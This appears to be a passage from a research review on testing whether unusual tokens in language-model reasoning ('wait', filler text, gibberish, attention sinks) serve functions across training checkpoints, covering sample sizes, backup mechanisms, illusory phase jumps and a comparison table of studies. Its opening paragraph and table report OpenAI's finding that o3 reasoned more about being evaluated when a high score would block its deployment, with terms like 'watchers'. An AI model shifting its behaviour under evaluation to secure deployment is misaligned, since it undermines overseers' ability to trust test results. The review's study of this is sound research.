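A word or type of reasoning may be useful only in certain contexts. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-235B with ten solved examples, every type of filler improved variable counting and none improved nested arithmetic. In OpenAI's study of the o3 checkpoints, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased during training in a scenario where a high score would block its deployment. It did not increase when a low score would block deployment instead.

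Suppose a word improves accuracy by 10 points on a tenth of problems and has no effect on the rest. The average effect over the whole test is 1 point, which again takes about 39,000 answers per arm to detect. On the relevant problems alone, fewer than 400 answers per arm are enough. But researchers have to choose those problems before seeing the results, because searching through enough subsets will turn up an effect by chance.

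Backup mechanisms can also hide a function. If a model can recover from a mistake by writing either "wait" or "however", removing either word may do no harm because the other still works. Removing both would reveal the function. Internal components can substitute for each other in the same way.

A backup mechanism that fades during training can produce the same order of events that the phase hypothesis predicts. Suppose "wait" has always helped the model catch mistakes, but an attention head can do the same job. At an early checkpoint, removing the word has no effect because the head compensates. If the head later takes on another role, removing the word begins to hurt performance, although the word's function has not changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to disable the head and remove the word together at the early checkpoint.

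### Phases that are not there

A gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump if the measure counts only complete success. If a solution needs 20 correct steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting all 20 right from 12% to 82%. Chen and Shwartz-Ziv's team checked for this problem in BERT. The abrupt changes remained when the team used continuous measures and when it plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

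Averaging over runs can also create a false jump. If one run in five gains 20 points between two checkpoints and the others stay flat, the average gains 4. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) traced a wide confidence interval near the end of one averaged curve to a single outlying checkpoint in one run.

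One study found that most learning curves were consistent across 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately, from transformers and two other types of network. Early in training, the models' predictions followed how common each word is. They then tracked more closely how often the word follows the previous one, then the previous two, and so on. From step 80 onwards, predictions from all the runs in one matched set correlated at 0.93 or higher. This is good evidence that the phases are real, but it is correlational and does not show that the models calculate these frequencies internally.

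A summary statistic can also hide an abrupt change. During RL-Zero, the share of uses of "wait" written with a comma fell by more than half, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900. A steady fall would give a rank correlation of −1 between this share and the training step, but the correlation was only −0.33. If several runs switch abruptly at different times, their average will look gradual. It is therefore best to plot each run separately before looking for phases in the average.

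### How existing studies compare

Ramji and colleagues came closest to showing the predicted order. They found that shuffling initially meaningless tokens did more harm after reinforcement learning than before it. But they had designed the warm-up to give the tokens a function, so the tokens were not by-products.

Each study of unintended patterns covers only part of the test. None has measured the effects of removing and replacing an odd word that appeared during training across a series of checkpoints. Anyone with enough computing power could do this for "wait" with the public OLMo-3 checkpoints, but only OpenAI can do it for o3's vocabulary.

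| Pattern and study | Frequency across checkpoints | Removal across checkpoints | Substitution across checkpoints | Blocked from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" (Kou and colleagues) | Measured | Inserted the word instead; inconclusive | Compared inserted words; inconclusive | Partly: runs began with or without the word |
| "Watchers", "scoreboard" (OpenAI) | Measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
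| Filler chosen by the model (Baherwani and colleagues) | Measured | Before and after training; no lasting benefit | Compared types of filler; no lasting benefit | Not tested |
| Illegible text in QwQ (Jose) | Not tested | Finished model only; accuracy fell | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gibberish in small models (Julian H and colleagues) | Measured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attention sinks (Xu; Qiu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues) | Measured | Disabled whole heads early and late; harm to copying disappeared | Not tested | Partly: gates removed most sinks at no clear cost, but gave heads another off switch |
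| Grammatical attention in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Measured | Not tested | Not tested | Tested; grammar scores fell |
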